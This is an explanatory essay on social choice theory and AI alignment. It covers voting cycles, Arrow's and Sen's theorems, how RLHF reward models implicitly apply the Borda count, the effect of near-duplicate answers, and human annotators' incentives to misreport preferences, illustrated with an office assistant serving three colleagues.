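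But a language model can write far more than four answers to a question. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people rank the answers according to a standard random model, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, and the chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero, even if some answers are more popular than others. The theorem is about simulated people, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate for four images will hold for thousands of possible paragraphs.

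Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. The procedure in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. That makes sense for careless errors, which are common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PRISM, a widely used set of human ratings, people gave conflicting scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* also lists disagreement between groups of annotators as a cause of cycles. In those cases, cleaning the data treats a real disagreement as an error.

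Whether majority rule produces a cycle also depends on the type of decision. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on how to split a £900 training budget, and each cares only about their own share. Under any split, at least one person gets something, and the other two can propose dividing that person's share between themselves. Both would gain, so their proposal wins by two votes to one, but it can then be beaten in the same way. Majority rule therefore always produces a cycle when people have rival interests in a divisible good, even if cycles are rare in elections for mayor.

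### Majorities that contradict each other

A group can be inconsistent even when it votes only on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the three colleagues agree that the assistant may share a file only if sharing it is both authorised and harmless.

| | Authorised? | Harmless? | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

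A majority accepts each reason for sharing the file, but a majority also opposes sharing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. The assistant can put the reasons to a vote and share the file, or put the decision to a vote and keep the file private. If it keeps the file private and Ana asks why, it can't give her a reason that a majority accepts.

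The better procedure depends partly on whether wrongly sharing a file is worse than wrongly withholding it. Suppose each person judges each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If sharing is authorised and harmless, voting on the reasons gets the right result about 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the decision about 70 per cent. If sharing is authorised but harmful, voting on the reasons wrongly shares the file about 9 per cent of the time, and voting on the decision about 7 per cent. Voting on the reasons is therefore better for routine files, but voting on the decision is safer if a leak would be disastrous.

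The same problem can arise when people vote on an AI system's written constitution one principle at a time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences over principles. Suppose everyone approves the rule about authorised and harmless files. Ana and Ben approve a principle that a manager's request counts as authorisation, and Ana and Chloe approve one that pay data are harmless once the names are removed. The constitution then tells the assistant to give managers anonymised pay data, which both Ben and Chloe oppose. The drafters could add an exception for pay data that a majority supports, but then the constitution would contradict itself, and somebody would have to decide which article takes precedence.

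When two principles conflict, the training process may determine which one prevails. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, which repeatedly draws one principle from a written set and has the model revise its answer to fit it. The principle drawn last may have more influence, much like the option that comes last in a series of votes. Drafters can catch some conflicts earlier by asking people to vote on sample decisions as well as on the principles.

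Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating the principles as voters that each rank the possible answers, but this can produce cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked AI models using measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. It searched through sets of three measures until it found a cycle, so the figure overstates how often a designer with one fixed set would get one.

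### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and asked whether any of them could meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
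- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. In one proof, a group is decisive if the rule follows its members whenever they agree, even if everyone else disagrees. By the third condition, Ana, Ben and Chloe together are decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group, so one of them must be decisive alone.

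The main step uses the cycle over late shifts. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive as a pair. Both prefer equal shares to exemption, so the rule must rank equal shares above exemption. If it also ranks turns above exemption, Ana's preference prevails over those of the other two. If it doesn't, turns is no higher than exemption and therefore lower than equal shares. Only Ben prefers equal shares to turns, so his preference then prevails over those of the other two.

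Suppose that person was Ana, and the comparison was turns against exemption. By independence, she wins that comparison whenever the other two oppose her, whatever anyone thinks of equal shares. Now suppose she ranks turns first, exemption second and equal shares third, while Ben and Chloe rank exemption first, equal shares second and turns third. The rule puts turns above exemption because of Ana, and exemption above equal shares because everyone agrees. To avoid a cycle, it must put turns above equal shares, so Ana has won a second comparison against both colleagues. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

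*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) presents the whole theorem as an extension of Condorcet's example. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) reaches a related impossibility result for systems that, like language models, learn from a sample of people's views on many issues and cannot adopt every combination of verdicts. This impossibility also depends on cycles, arising when at least one issue has a particular cyclical structure.

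### Does this make universally aligned AI impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that it does, at least for AI that developers train democratically on human feedback. His argument has two parts. The first uses Arrow's theorem:

1. Training combines the judgements of several raters, each of whom can rank the model's possible outputs.
2. A democratic procedure has to treat the raters equally and meet Arrow's conditions.
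3. No procedure can do so, and therefore no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI.

The second part uses a theorem by Amartya Sen:

4. Each person has some private matters on which their own preference should prevail.
5. No procedure can guarantee this to even two people if it must also respect unanimous preferences and work for every possible set of preferences.
6. So a model trained this way will always violate somebody's private preferences, and universal alignment is impossible.

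The first premise is an idealisation, as the inconsistent ratings in PRISM show, but Arrow's theorem would still apply if raters were consistent. The second premise is the weak one, because equal treatment doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives. A rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking treats everyone alike and never produces a cycle, although adding a third option can change the order of the first two. Many democratic rules remain, each with a known fault, so "no unique voting rule" is true but much weaker than "no acceptable voting rule".

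Mishra's example supports the weaker conclusion. Thirty per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Majorities prefer output 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Output 2 wins if only first choices count. Output 1 wins with 55 per cent if output 3, which has the fewest first choices, is eliminated and its votes go to those raters' second choice. Mishra attributes each result to the wrong rule. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, which is good advice because the same feedback can produce different models under different rules.

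To illustrate Sen's theorem, suppose the office assistant can send a joke about religion to Ana, to Ben or to nobody. Ana would most like nobody to receive it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ana to receive it, because he thinks it would loosen her up, but would rather read it himself than have it go to nobody. If Ana decides whether she receives the joke, the assistant can't send it to her, since she prefers nobody to get it. If Ben decides whether he receives it, the assistant can't send it to nobody, since he would rather read it. But both would rather it went to Ana than to Ben, so respecting their unanimous preference rules out Ben too, which leaves no option.

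The conflict arises because Ana and Ben each have preferences about what the other reads. If the assistant ignores those preferences and gives each of them a separate setting, Ben gets the joke, Ana doesn't, and both control their own messages. This overrides a unanimous preference, but the loss seems small because that preference rests on two people's wish to interfere with each other. Mishra's reading of Sen, that at most one rater's private preferences can be respected, holds only for a designer who refuses to override such unanimous preferences.

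Mishra's example for this part doesn't produce a conflict. Two raters judge three statements about whether a political party is fascist. One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the first rater decide between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. Statement 2 respects both rights, and neither of the others is better for both raters. A claim about a political party is also hard to regard as one rater's private business.

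Mishra writes that any AI built with human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This claim also goes beyond both theorems, which show that every rule fails for some possible set of preferences, not that it fails for the people who actually use a given model. The claim may well be true, since people disagree about a great deal.

### Which condition to give up

Conitzer and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to set out a designer's choices. One choice is to accept a dictator. Ranking by seniority does this, and it is consistent because the group's ranking is Ana's ranking. They say that a designer who has only people's rankings and wants no dictator, ruling clique or veto holder must weaken independence instead.

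A group must still choose a voting rule, and that choice can change the winner. In their example, 23 people rank options A, B and C. The Borda count, a points system, picks C. Eliminating the option with the fewest first choices picks A. A third method, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B. Conitzer and colleagues suggest keeping a weaker form of independence, under which adding a near-copy of one option does not change which of the others wins. This matters for chatbots because they can write the same answer in dozens of ways.

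Weakening independence does not settle the late shifts, because the three rankings are symmetrical. Any voting rule that treats the people alike and the options alike must produce a three-way tie. The assistant could break the tie by drawing lots, giving each option a one-in-three chance. Liu and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, a similar training method in which two models compete to give answers that people prefer. They prove that the ideal result mixes several answers exactly when no answer is a Condorcet winner. This solution is closely related to what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Mixing suits questions of opinion, where always giving one answer would exclude every other view, but it doesn't suit the confidential file, because an assistant with a one-in-three chance of sharing the file each time will eventually share it.

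Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If Ana and Ben have mild preferences about the shifts but Chloe has a child to collect, the rule can't take that difference into account.

| | Turns | Equal shares | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Sum** | 11 | 11 | **19** |

The rankings are the same as before, but exemption now wins easily. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops this approach for cases where each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. It shows how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and tests the method on real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and food distribution. Someone still has to compare one person's points with another's, but when Chloe has a child waiting at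 a nursery, a rough comparison is better than assuming all three people have the same amount at stake.

The remaining option is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. If Ana wants the office at 19 degrees, Chloe at 21 and Ben at 23, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own, 21 beats any other temperature by at least two votes to one. More generally, three options can't form a cycle if the number of people is odd and they all agree that a particular option isn't the worst. The late shifts fail this test because each rule is somebody's last choice. But if Chloe, after talking to Ben, decided that equal shares would at least be easier to plan around than turns, nobody would rank equal shares last, and it would beat both other rules. An assistant that finds a cycle should therefore tell the group about it and ask what each person has at stake, and draw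 lots only if the cycle remains.

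## How training on human feedback settles disagreement

The people whose comparisons train a language model usually don't meet, so they can't talk through their disagreements. Instead, the developer fits one reward model to their pooled judgements, which amounts to using a voting rule that the developer may never have chosen.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The standard formula for fitting a reward model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers $y$ and $z$ to the same request have scores $r(y)$ and $r(z)$, the probability that someone prefers $y$ is

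$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 0.41 predicts that 60 per cent will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable, which are those that minimise the loss, the sum of $-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$ over all the comparisons. If everyone has the same taste and their choices differ only because of noise, this recovers the shared taste. If their tastes differ, there may be no scores that fit their choices, in which case minimising the loss produces a compromise.

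Halpern and colleagues derive what the compromise is. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, pairs the answers at random, and can give each answer any score it likes. Let $P(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count an answer as tying with itself. At the minimum, a small change in $r(y)$ no longer lowers the loss, so its derivative is zero, which gives

$$\sum_z P(y,z)=\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

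The left side adds up how often $y$ actually wins against each answer, and the right side adds up how often the model predicts it will win. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. The fitted model therefore ranks answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is again the Borda count ranking, because the Borda count gives an answer one point for each other answer it beats in a person's ranking.

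Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for feedback from people who differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't include. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

The Borda count can reject a majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), three people rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6. Red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last, but the paper counts the result as a failure. Critics usually complain that such compromises favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

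Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote. Blue then wins, but a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

### One more answer can change the winner

Suppose a hundred employees compare two replies to a question about parental leave. Sixty prefer $x$, which is brief, and forty prefer $y$, which is thorough, so $x$ gets the higher score. Then someone adds $y'$, a copy of $y$ with one clumsy sentence. The sixty rank the replies $x, y, y'$ and the forty rank them $y, y', x$.

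| | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| $y$ | 1 | 2 | **140** |
| $y'$ | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Now $y$ wins, even though nobody's preference between $x$ and $y$ has changed. Solving the equation above gives scores of about 0.31 for $y$, 0 for $x$ and −1.24 for $y'$. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer $y$ to $x$, although only 40 per cent do.

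The number of near-copies of an answer in the data depends largely on how the developer generated the answers, which has nothing to do with what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a weighted loss to deal with near-copies of answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, so near-copies share the weight that one of them would have had alone. They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the scores as little as the developer likes, provided that the data match the population's true percentages for every pair, the loss penalizes large scores, and people's opinions of an answer change only gradually as the answer changes.

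The parental-leave example breaks the last condition. The two thorough replies, $y$ and $y'$, are almost identical in wording, so gradual change would split people almost evenly between them, but everyone prefers $y$. If $x$ has a weight of one half and the two copies have a quarter each, $y$ still wins. With those weights, $x$ would win if fewer than 90 per cent of people preferred $y$ to $y'$, compared with fewer than 80 per cent without them. The weights therefore help a little here but don't solve the problem.

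They do solve it for copies that people can't tell apart. Suppose the third reply, $z$, is just a link to the leave policy, and that 60 per cent prefer $x$ to $y$, 70 per cent prefer $x$ to $z$ and 85 per cent prefer $y$ to $z$. On average, $x$ wins 65 per cent of its comparisons and $y$ wins 62.5 per cent. Adding an exact copy of $z$ raises these figures to 66.7 and 70 per cent, so $y$ overtakes $x$ because its strong result against $z$ now counts twice. With the weighted loss, the two links share the weight that $z$ had alone, and $x$ stays ahead.

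Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies, after which art did. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly moved. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem and do not claim to know how common it is in practice. A developer who uses the weights has to decide how to measure closeness, for example whether a polite refusal is a near-copy of a rude one.

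### Overruling a unanimous preference

If each answer's score can be set independently, the fitted reward model never reverses a preference everyone shares. But a useful reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from features of the answer. Changing the weight of one feature changes the scores of many answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest model of this kind, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that for some populations the fitted model ranks one answer above another even though everybody prefers the second. Let the loss $\ell(d)$ be the penalty when the rejected answer scores $d$ more than the preferred one. Their result covers the standard loss and every other loss that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and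 never decreasing.

Here is a version of their example with numbers filled in. Three answers have the following amounts of detail and warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |

Each answer also has a near-copy with very slightly less detail. The near-copy of $c$, called $c'$, also has more warmth, by half the amount of detail it loses. Sixty per cent of people value detail at 1 per unit and warmth at 3. The other 40 per cent value detail at −1 and do not care about warmth. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, the larger group because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail and the smaller group because it is less detailed.

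The standard loss gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of almost zero. Sixty per cent of people prefer $a$ to $b$, which differ only in detail. The same percentage prefer $b$ to $c$, and the difference in detail is the same, so detail alone accounts for that preference. Since $c'$ has less detail than $c$, the model gives it a lower score, even though everyone prefers $c'$. Averaging the two groups' own weights would have given 0.2 for detail and 1.8 for warmth, which ranks $c'$ above $c$.

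Ge and colleagues show that a different procedure avoids the failure. It considers only the answers that some choice of weights could put first without reversing a unanimous preference. It puts first the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills the other places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) later proposed another algorithm for linear reward models. On both synthetic and real data, this algorithm overrode unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard fit did.

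Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, although Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to some richer models. Developers will seldom find a pair of answers that everyone ranks the same way for opposite reasons. The example is still worrying, because a model that can get a unanimous preference wrong can presumably also get one shared by 90 per cent of people wrong.

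### Strong preferences and mild ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students in the United States apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most students, but low-income students may never find out how they could afford to go.

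A comparison records which answer someone preferred, not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with a mild preference sometimes choose the other answer, so a developer could estimate the strength of one person's preference by asking them many times. The developer cannot estimate the average strength of preference in this way from comparisons pooled across people. Suppose everyone mildly prefers $x$ to $y$, with a gap of 0.41 in their personal scores. Then 60 per cent of comparisons favour $x$. If instead 70 per cent of people prefer $x$ by 1.79 and 30 per cent prefer $y$ by 10, 60 per cent of comparisons still favour $x$, but the average gap is about 1.75 in favour of $y$.

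Procaccia and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two people and two answers, even if the developer has unlimited data. For any method the developer uses and any margin of error, there are two people whose average scores the method will get wrong by at least that margin. The problem would disappear if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the strength of the preference, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the chance levels off as it nears 100 per cent.

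Developers could collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of opinions in a population, if those opinions have a suitable structure. How long someone takes to choose can also be a clue to how strongly they feel.

### How much welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much harm these problems can do. In their model, each person gives each answer a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta=5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

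They define a training method's distortion as the best average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of what was possible. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

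$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta=5$.

Suppose that 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At $\beta=5$, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but a method cannot identify it from even splits alone.

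The standard method can do worse than this minimum, especially because developers usually limit how far training may move the language model from its starting point.

| | No limit on change | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Standard reward model | at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
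| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |

The exponential loss arises when the answers that people compare differ greatly from those the model can easily produce. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer, $c$, which the model almost never writes. The reward model then fits the comparisons with $c$ closely but fits the comparison between the other answers, $a$ and $b$, badly. A tiny group that loves $b$ can cause the reward model to score it above $a$, although most people prefer $a$. Training cannot move the model as far as $c$, so the model learns to produce $b$ instead. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when the comparisons use the model's own typical answers.

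The paper also applies its analysis to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' comparisons. In theory, the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one ranked lower.

All of these bounds are for the worst case, so they show what a method can guarantee rather than what it usually does. They also cover only one request at a time and assume that the model can learn any mixture of answers to it.

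### Evidence from real data

There is less evidence about how often real models lose minority views. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites studies in which models captured the majority's preferences well but repeatedly got minority annotators' preferences wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work showing that the mix of annotators and the way a developer handles their disagreements can change how the trained model behaves.

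Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. A standard reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which aim each comparison served. The researchers trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and it detected where the two aims clashed. When they judged answers cautiously, by the low end of the range, the model was much less likely to give the higher score to answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules. This is good evidence that a single score can hide an important disagreement, although this one was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people.

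Some apparent disagreement among annotators is only carelessness. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer who wants to protect minority views therefore has to check that dissenting labels reflect real views and not carelessness. But the large shift also shows that the removed annotators tended to err in one direction, so discarding them is not a neutral way to clean the data.

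A minority can also lose out after the reward model is finished. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where a larger $k$ means stronger training. Take the original two replies about parental leave, and assume that the model was equally likely to write either. At $k=1$ it writes the brief one 60 per cent of the time, which matches the employees' preferences. At $k=5$ it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at $k=10$ it does so 98 per cent of the time. The reward model has measured the split correctly, but the forty employees who like thorough replies almost never get one. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse and cite studies that found majority views amplified and answers less varied after training. To measure it in a commercial chatbot, researchers would need the developer's comparisons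 and a record of who made each one.

### Answering by lot

A developer can also use the percentage of people who prefer each answer to each other answer, instead of scores. One method, the maximal lottery, picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat its pick more than half the time on average. In the parental-leave example it always picks $x$, with or without the clumsy copy, because most people prefer $x$ to each other answer.

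In Mishra's cycle, output 1 beats output 2 by 55 per cent to 45, output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. The maximal lottery picks output 1 50 per cent of the time, output 2 40 per cent and output 3 10 per cent. Against output 1, for instance, the lottery wins exactly half the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. It ties when it draws output 1, wins 45 per cent of the time when it draws output 2, and wins 70 per cent of the time when it draws output 3.

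Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. It looks for the model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ gives the preferred answer}).$$

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the link between Nash learning and maximal lotteries. In their controlled experiments, models trained with Nash learning were better than models trained in the standard way at following majority preferences and at handling cycles and irrelevant options. Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person (table of bounds). If the developer limits how far training may change the model, this guarantee holds only relative to other models within the same limit.

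But the guarantee is about the average, so a group can still get nothing. When 60 per cent prefer $x$ and 40 per cent prefer $y$, a maximal lottery always gives everyone $x$. A random dictatorship, one of the rules studied in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, picks one person at random and follows their preferences, so the minority would get $y$ 40 per cent of the time. Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that inexact copies can, however close they are.

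Language models already choose their words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question often get differently worded replies. If an assistant also chooses its answer by lottery, the position it takes can vary too. It hardly matters if one employee gets a brief reply and another a thorough one. But if Ana and Ben each ask whether their manager treated Chloe unfairly, and the assistant tells Ana yes and Ben no, each will take the reply as the assistant's considered view. Each user hears only one side, even though the lottery gives every side a hearing across thousands of conversations. On a contested question, I think the assistant should usually say that people disagree and set out the main answers.

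### Keeping several reward models

To set out the main answers, the assistant needs some record of them. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe how to train several reward models instead of one, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. For the two replies about parental leave, three out of five models would prefer the brief one and two the thorough one. The method works without a record of who made which comparison. The paper shows that a few models can come close to the right percentages, and in its tests the group matched people's actual disagreements better than a single reward model did.

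The developer can train a separate language model on each reward model. It can then pick one of these language models at random, show the user several answers, or let each user choose a model, and this last option is a step towards a personal model. Picking at random would give the forty employees their thorough reply 40 per cent of the time, whereas a maximal lottery would never give it to them.

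Reward models can match the percentages without resembling real people. Suppose half the employees in one group rank three replies $x, y, z$ and the other half rank them $z, y, x$. In a second group, half rank them $y, x, z$ and the other half $z, x, y$. Every pair of replies splits evenly in both groups. An assistant looking for a compromise should offer $y$ to the first group and $x$ to the second, because those are the replies that everyone in each group ranks second. Reward models fitted only to the percentages cannot show which group the assistant is serving, but asking each employee to rank all three replies would.

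## Misreporting preferences to steer the system

Suppose the office assistant asks Ana, Ben and Chloe for their ideal temperatures and sets the thermostat to the average. Their true ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, so honest reports give 21. If Chloe says 37 instead, the average is $(18+20+37)/3=25$, and the thermostat is set to her ideal.

Chloe lies because the assistant also acts for Ana and Ben, who want a different setting. If it served only her, it would set the heating to whatever she reported, and she would have no reason to lie.

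Ana and Ben can lie too. If the assistant accepts any report from 10 to 40 degrees, Ana will report 10 and Chloe 40, and Ben will then have to report 10 to get the 20 degrees he wants. None of them can gain by changing only their own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The room ends up at a sensible temperature, but every report is false, and Ana's and Ben's are identical even though they want different temperatures.

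### Taking the median

The assistant could use the middle report instead of the average. If everyone reports honestly, the middle report is 20. It is still 20 if Chloe says 37. She can change it only by reporting less than 20, which would make the room colder. Ana can only make the room warmer, and Ben already has his ideal temperature. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences.

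The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal temperature and likes the room less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Single-peaked preferences also prevented cycles in the majority votes on the thermostat. Suppose instead that Chloe's second choice is 18 degrees, because the company lets people work from home when the office is that cold. If she reports 18, the median falls from 20 to 18, so she gains by lying.

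The median also doesn't account for how much each person cares. If everyone loses one point for each degree away from their ideal, the median serves the group well, with a total loss of 7 points against 8 for the average. But if Chloe has a medical condition and loses five points per degree, the total loss is 27 points at 20 degrees and only 12 at 25, yet the median is still 20. The assistant could ask how strongly each person feels, but then Ana has a reason to exaggerate too.

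### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Few decisions are as simple as choosing a temperature. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules that always pick a single outcome are dictatorships, in which one particular person always gets their favourite. Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a whole group ranking, while this one applies even if the group needs only a winner.

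Reward models are vulnerable to the same misreporting, because they rank answers by Borda count when they have enough comparisons. In the parental-leave example, the thorough reply $y$ beat the brief reply $x$ by 140 points to 120 once the list included $y'$, a clumsy copy of $y$. If 21 of the 60 employees who like $x$ best pretend to prefer the clumsy copy to the original, $y$ drops to 119 points and $x$ wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should choose incentives, sampling methods and aggregation rules that are robust to annotators' attempts to steer the result.

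Even when a system chooses at random, few rules are safe from manipulation. Gibbard later extended his theorem to lotteries, showing that a rule nobody can manipulate must be a random mixture of rules that let one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries and rules that allow only two outcomes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies this result to systems that learn from several people.

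Several conditions of the theorem matter for AI systems. It assumes that people's preferences can take almost any form. If preferences are single-peaked, a system can choose the median without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences in real tasks usually have this shape, since a task may have several good solutions with worse ones in between. The theorem also assumes that nobody pays. An auction can charge people for the cost their bids impose on others, but few employers would charge Chloe for warmer air. Finally, the theorem applies only when there are at least three options. In a majority vote between two, nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, but somebody still has to decide which two options to offer.

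Fickinger and colleagues show that, for one common way of learning from people's behaviour, a computer can quickly find the lie that most benefits the person telling it. A system that learns this way therefore can't rely on the best lie being too difficult to find.

### Showing preferences through work

In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves several people whose preferences it doesn't know. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, each person first does some work while the robot watches, and then the robot acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The common learning method pools these demonstrations and matches their average features, such as how much time people spend in each part of a room. With $N$ people, someone who wants to bring the average to a particular target should aim to demonstrate

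$$N\times\text{target}-\text{the sum of everyone else's demonstrations}.$$

For the thermostat, this is $3\times25-(18+20)=37$, which is Chloe's lie.

Whether a person gains by lying about their preferences depends on what the others want. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people and a robot on a small grid. One person's best demonstration was honest when the other had similar tastes, but misleading when the other wanted something quite different.

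The proposed way around the theorem is to make people experience the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose the three colleagues first work in separate offices, where the assistant observes how each sets the heating, and then move into a shared room. Chloe can still bring the average to 25 by keeping her own office at 37, but she has to work at that temperature. Each day there is 12 degrees hotter than she likes, and each later day in the shared room is 4 degrees closer to her preference than it would have been. If every degree matters equally to her, lying benefits her only if she spends more than three times as long in the shared room as in her own.

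Fickinger and colleagues call a system "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own work. They write person $i$'s total reward as

$$\beta R_i(\text{own work})+R_i(\text{robot's later action}),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the person's own work. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, honesty is the best policy whenever $\beta$ is greater than $M$, whatever rule the robot uses. The reason is easy to see when each person and the robot make one choice each. Choosing anything but your favourite costs at least $\beta$, and the most you can gain from the robot in return is $M$. If the gap between someone's best and second-best options is only $\gamma$, the weight must exceed $M/\gamma$.

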